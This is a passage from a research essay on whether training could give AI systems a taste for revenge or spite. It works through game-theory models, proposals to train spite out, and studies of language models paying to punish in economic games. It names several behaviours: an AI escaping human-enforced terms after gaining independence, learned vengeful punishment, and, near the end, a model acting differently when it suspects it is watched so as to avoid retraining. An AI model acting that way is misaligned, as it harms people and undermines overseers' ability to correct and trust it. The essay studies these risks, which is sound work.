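where κ is what the AI can produce from one unit of resources, x is the share that people need, and 0.63 is human welfare before AI on the model's scale. If κ is 1,000 and people need 5%, the weight must be at least 0.988. If they need only a billionth, which is closer to what Greenblatt has in mind, the minimum falls below 0.000002.

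The exact weights mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two sides' gains. But they help explain why Greenblatt thinks an AI's slight concern for people could save them, while Mohseni thinks people might need a nearly perfectly aligned AI. Greenblatt asks only whether people stay alive, while Mohseni asks whether they live as well as before. Mohseni's stronger conclusion also assumes that the AI's use for resources grows much faster than people learn to live on less.

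Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's view. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything that people have, people would be no worse off if bargaining failed. But an AI that outbid them for land, energy and materials would harm them without attacking. Mohseni therefore recommends binding an AI to future terms while humans can still stop it from becoming independent. If they wait, the AI can dictate the terms, and it may be able to get around whatever was supposed to enforce them.

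The AI gains nothing from human suffering in either formal model. An AI that wanted revenge would give something up by leaving people unharmed, so it would demand more in return for peace and might reject a settlement that an indifferent AI would accept.

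## Whether training could give an AI a taste for revenge

An AI that wanted revenge would probably have acquired that desire in training. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well. If a vengeful system and a calculating one behave alike throughout training, they get the same score, so training does not select against vengefulness. They might act differently only after a victory, when the calculating system stops punishing its enemies and the vengeful one continues.

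In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk described four ways training could make an AI spiteful. They count a taste for revenge as one kind of spite, along with a wish to harm people in general or a particular group. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to keep the ones they have, so a taste for revenge could last long after training.

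### Four routes to spite

Spite can make threats believable. Suppose two trading agents want the same contract, worth 10. If one backs down, the other gets it, and if neither does, each loses 5. An agent that would rather lose 5 than see its rival win never backs down, and a rival that knows this does better by backing down. The spiteful agent then scores 10, and training reinforces whatever made it stubborn. Like Smith's temper in Frank's story of the briefcase, spite works only if others can recognise it. It also works less well as more agents become spiteful, because two spiteful agents that meet each lose 5.

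Spite can also help an agent when developers rank agents against each other and keep the winner. For example, an agent with 10 points is losing to a rival with 12. If it can give up 1 point to remove 3 from the rival, doing so twice lets it win by 8 to 6. If the developers looked only at its own score, it would lose 2 points for nothing. Selection for spite is strongest when there are few competitors, because an agent that ruins one rival out of a hundred mostly helps the other ninety-nine. This kind of selection rewards harming rivals whether or not they have done the agent any harm, so it would favour a general wish to harm others over a wish for revenge.

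Developers often rank language models' answers too, by asking people which of two answers is better. But neither answer can sabotage the other, so this kind of ranking doesn't reward spite in the same way.

The third route is imitation. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, and developers often train them further on human demonstrations or ratings. People sometimes retaliate when they gain nothing by it, as the Zurich punishers did in hidden games. An AI that learns to copy such people might acquire their motive as well as their behaviour. Or it might learn only to describe revenge convincingly, as a novelist can.

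The last route is a failure of generalisation, in which an AI learns a habit that works in training and then applies it in situations where it doesn't work. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think something similar may have happened to humans. Vengefulness probably began as a deterrent, but according to a 2019 review they quote, people choosing a punishment focus more on whether it matches the offence than on whether it will prevent another one.

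### A punishment that training never tests

The researchers give a toy example of how training could leave an AI far too harsh. The example uses grim trigger, a game theory strategy of cooperating until the other player cheats once and then never cooperating again.

Suppose two agents play many rounds with the payoffs from the earlier example of two states that can raid each other. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and an agent that cheats while the other cooperates gets 7. A payoff is worth nine-tenths as much if it comes one round later. Cheating gains 3 at once but loses 3 in each later round without cooperation.

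| Punishment for cheating once | What the cheat loses, valued today |
|---|---|
| One round without cooperation | 2.7 |
| Two rounds | 5.1 |
| No cooperation ever again | 27 |

Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, and further rounds add no deterrence. But if both agents expect punishment and never cheat, an agent scores 4 in every round whether it would punish for two rounds or forever, so training doesn't favor either. Training could just as easily produce an agent that enjoys making cheaters suffer, especially if "harm whoever cheats" is simpler to learn than how to calculate how much punishment is useful.

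After training, the agent may meet a partner that cheats once, perhaps by mistake. The grim agent then never cooperates again, and so it also gives up 3 in every round. No example in its training penalized this.

Mistakes during training would change that. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), a study of strategies written by language models, ran some matches with a 10% chance that each player's choice would flip. At that rate at least one player errs in 19% of rounds, so two grim agents would stop cooperating after about five rounds on average. They would score terribly in a thousand-round match, and training on such matches would push them towards forgiveness. The toy example is therefore most worrying for punishments that training almost never triggers, such as whatever an AI would do to an enemy after winning a war.

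### When stubborn punishers do better

A similar choice between fixed and flexible punishment arises in biological evolution. In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (2017), Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues studied a game between a thief and a victim using evolutionary analysis, simulated learners and experiments on people. Each player can be flexible and learn from results, or rigid and do the same thing whatever happens. Flexibility helps a player adapt to different opponents, but the player can also learn bad habits that an opponent exploits.

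Suppose each theft moves 5 points from the victim to the thief. Punishing it takes another 1 from the victim and 8 from the thief, so a thief who always gets punished loses 3 by stealing. The thief needs ten punishments to learn this. A flexible victim learns much sooner that punishing turns a loss of 5 into a loss of 6, so it stops punishing, and the thief then steals at every opportunity.

A rigid victim keeps punishing and loses 60 over the first ten thefts, after which the thief stops. A flexible victim has lost about 60 after twelve thefts and keeps losing 5 on each later theft. But if the thief is also rigid and never learns, the rigid victim loses 6 every time and would do better to give up.

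Which type wins therefore depends on how quickly each side learns, and Morris and colleagues reached the same general conclusion. An earlier version by MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014) is titled *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, a combination familiar from human life. Theft is easy to learn because it is rewarded at once, whereas the reward for punishing comes late. Evolution can overcome this delay by making punishment satisfying in itself, so that the victim keeps punishing until the thief has learned.

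In another model, from *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, retaliation can evolve when others can find out, at some cost, whom an individual has recently punished. Either process could leave an agent with a taste for punishment that persists even when the thief is dead and nobody is watching. An AI trained against opponents that also learn could face similar pressure, but only if its training rewarded it for results over many rounds. A system that could work out the long-term benefit of punishing would not need a taste for it.

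### Training against spite

The researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk propose judging agents by their own results instead of their rank, and giving them some reward for helping others. They also propose searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalising it there, which would expose some of the harsh punishments that ordinary training never triggers.

Developers could replace training games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove games like the contract dispute, in which stubbornness works because the other side gives way. They could also filter vengeful examples out of the data and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts.

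All this requires a way to tell spite from useful punishment. Developers would want an AI to punish sometimes, because one that never did would invite cheating, but a single act of punishment rarely reveals the motive behind it. The researchers suggest that, in principle, an AI should perhaps have an updateless policy on punishment, though they think this may be difficult in practice. Such an AI might sometimes carry out a threat that had already failed, which an observer could easily mistake for revenge.

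One objection to making an AI less vengeful is that it may be easier to exploit. Suppose an AI that shares human values has to bargain with a misaligned one. If the misaligned AI knows that its opponent will never retaliate out of spite, it may offer a worse deal.

The researchers reply that other agents probably won't react much to such a change, since those agents may not know enough about the AI's training to judge how spiteful it is, or may already have committed to a bargaining strategy. The researchers also expect these measures to matter most when alignment fails. In that case, the AI that becomes easier to exploit is misaligned anyway, so human values lose less. They conclude that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

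If others cannot see how spiteful an AI is, its spite cannot frighten them, so training is unlikely to favour spite as a way to make threats believable. In evolutionary models that the researchers cite, preferences about other players' welfare gain no advantage when nobody can observe them. The more convincing the first part of this reply is, the less there is to fear from the first route, though it does not affect the other three.

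Nobody knows whether developers who fail to align an AI could still influence how spiteful it is. If an AI's final goals grow out of motives it picks up early in training, developers would have to predict both those motives and what they become. If the early stages hardly matter, developers could influence the goals only through the scoring used in training and the kinds of goal the AI learns most easily. The researchers were not confident that either approach would work, but thought some of the measures might take little enough effort to be worth trying.

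### Language models that pay to punish

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) included an early attempt to test models for harshness. The test used scenarios in which a model had to choose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment for someone who had broken an agreement. Since 2025, researchers have more often had language models play the games that economists use to study people.

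In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public-goods game. They could join a group that allowed sanctions, where members could use a token to take 3 from another member or give them 1. People in a comparable experiment from 2006 punished 1.66 times for every reward. All nine model versions rewarded more than they punished, ranging from 0.00 punishments per reward for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting. The o3-mini figure comes from a single run.

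Other models often punish. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that in a typical model's public-goods games, at least one player paid to punish another in 97% of runs, though two Qwen3 models never punished. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the amount a player could contribute. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

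Punishment that fails to deter is not necessarily revenge. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in ten-round, four-player games in which players could punish each other anonymously. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the players who gave the most, and two of those did so even more strongly in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. No model clearly punished more after being punished (correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.12). The overall pattern looks more like confusion than anger, but the results are rough because the targets changed a lot with the wording and the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment.

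The motive is even harder to identify in games where retaliation means refusing to cooperate. In a 2025 study of repeated games, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after its partner defected once. This strategy, called grim trigger, punishes the partner, but it also protects the player from another betrayal.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used games with only one round, so the punisher could not benefit if the target behaved better later. Each model was run 100 times, as the victim of selfish behaviour and as an uninvolved observer.

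| Model | Punished as the victim | Punished as an observer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 |

None of these models punished more often for itself than for somebody else. The Zurich men punished less when the trustee had cheated a bystander than when they had been cheated themselves. The models seem to be enforcing a fairness rule more than avenging an injury, unless some other difference between the two games explains the pattern. The OpenAI and Google models that reason at length before answering punished less than those that do not, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more as an observer.

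*Outraged AI*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), examined how much punishers would give up. An observer with 10 points watched someone divide 30 points with another player, and could give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The experiment compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants that ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The models punished more often than people, with odds about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. Punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. People punished less as the price of punishing rose. The price generally had less effect on the models, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose. Both people and models punished more when the experimenters asked them to rate their emotions during the task.

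An agent that punishes almost regardless of what it loses by doing so might carry on after a war. But the points were worth nothing to the models. The Zurich men could have taken the money home, whereas a model that gives up 9 points loses only a number in its instructions. Its answer may show how it thinks a fair-minded person would behave, and the emotion ratings are also text it has learned to produce.

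Even so, further training can change what models do in such games. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes work that estimated GPT-4o's preferences from its choices. Its dislike of having less than others was close to the human level, at 0.18 against 0.16, but its dislike of having more was nearly three times as strong. Training on a few hundred artificial examples was enough to make the model behave more like a selfish agent or a more principled one, and the principled examples also made it much better at resisting attempts to get round its safety rules. The researchers did not try to train a taste for revenge, but examples of pointless retaliation could perhaps create one in the same way.

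Researchers have also begun to put language models in charge of simulated nuclear powers, for example in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Escalation in a crisis is weak evidence of a taste for revenge, because the model may be trying to make the enemy back down or to prevent another strike. Researchers would learn more if they continued the simulation after one side surrendered and asked the winning model what to do with the loser.

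### How to test for retribution

None of these experiments reports how much a model punishes when the game is over and the target will never find out. In the one-round games, the punisher had nothing left to gain, but the experimenters did not test whether it mattered that the target knew about the punishment. Teo's players knew there would be ten rounds, but he gives no separate figure for punishment in the last one.

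*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), which used language models to simulate human participants, comes closest to testing hidden punishment. Of the simulated participants, 64.8% punished selfish behaviour when others could see the decision and later choose whether to trust the punisher, and 48.9% did when nobody else could see it. So about a quarter of the punishment depended on an audience. The rest could be retribution or an attempt to teach the target a lesson.

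A better test would combine a last round with secrecy and, like the Zurich experiment, include a comparison with losses caused by a computer. Suppose a model spent the following amounts on punishment.

| Situation | Tokens spent | Motives that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Early round, target finds out | 4 | Better treatment later, a message to the target, retribution, dislike of inequality |
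| Last round, target finds out | 3 | A message, retribution, dislike of inequality |
| Last round, target never finds out | 2 | Retribution, dislike of inequality |
| The same, but a computer caused the loss | 0.5 | Dislike of inequality |

The difference between the last two rows, 1.5 tokens, would be the best estimate of retribution. The experimenters could then increase the number of tokens the model must give up to punish, to see when it stopped punishing. The tokens would have to be useful to the model, for instance as steps it needs to finish a task. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as the games with worthless points.

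Strong models may be better subjects for this than the ones Teo used. His models didn't take the last round into account when deciding how much to contribute, but he cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models stopped cooperating at the end of a game. A model that understands that the game is ending should also understand that punishment can no longer improve how others treat it.

Secrecy is harder to arrange for an AI than for a person. A model may suspect that its developers read everything it does, and hold back in the supposedly secret round to avoid retraining. It may also recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer, so the experimenters would need to disguise the game and vary the payoffs. To make the game more like a takeover, they could give the model an opponent that had attacked it and could no longer act. The model could then leave the opponent alone, give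 up a little of its payoff to guard it, or give up more to make it suffer.
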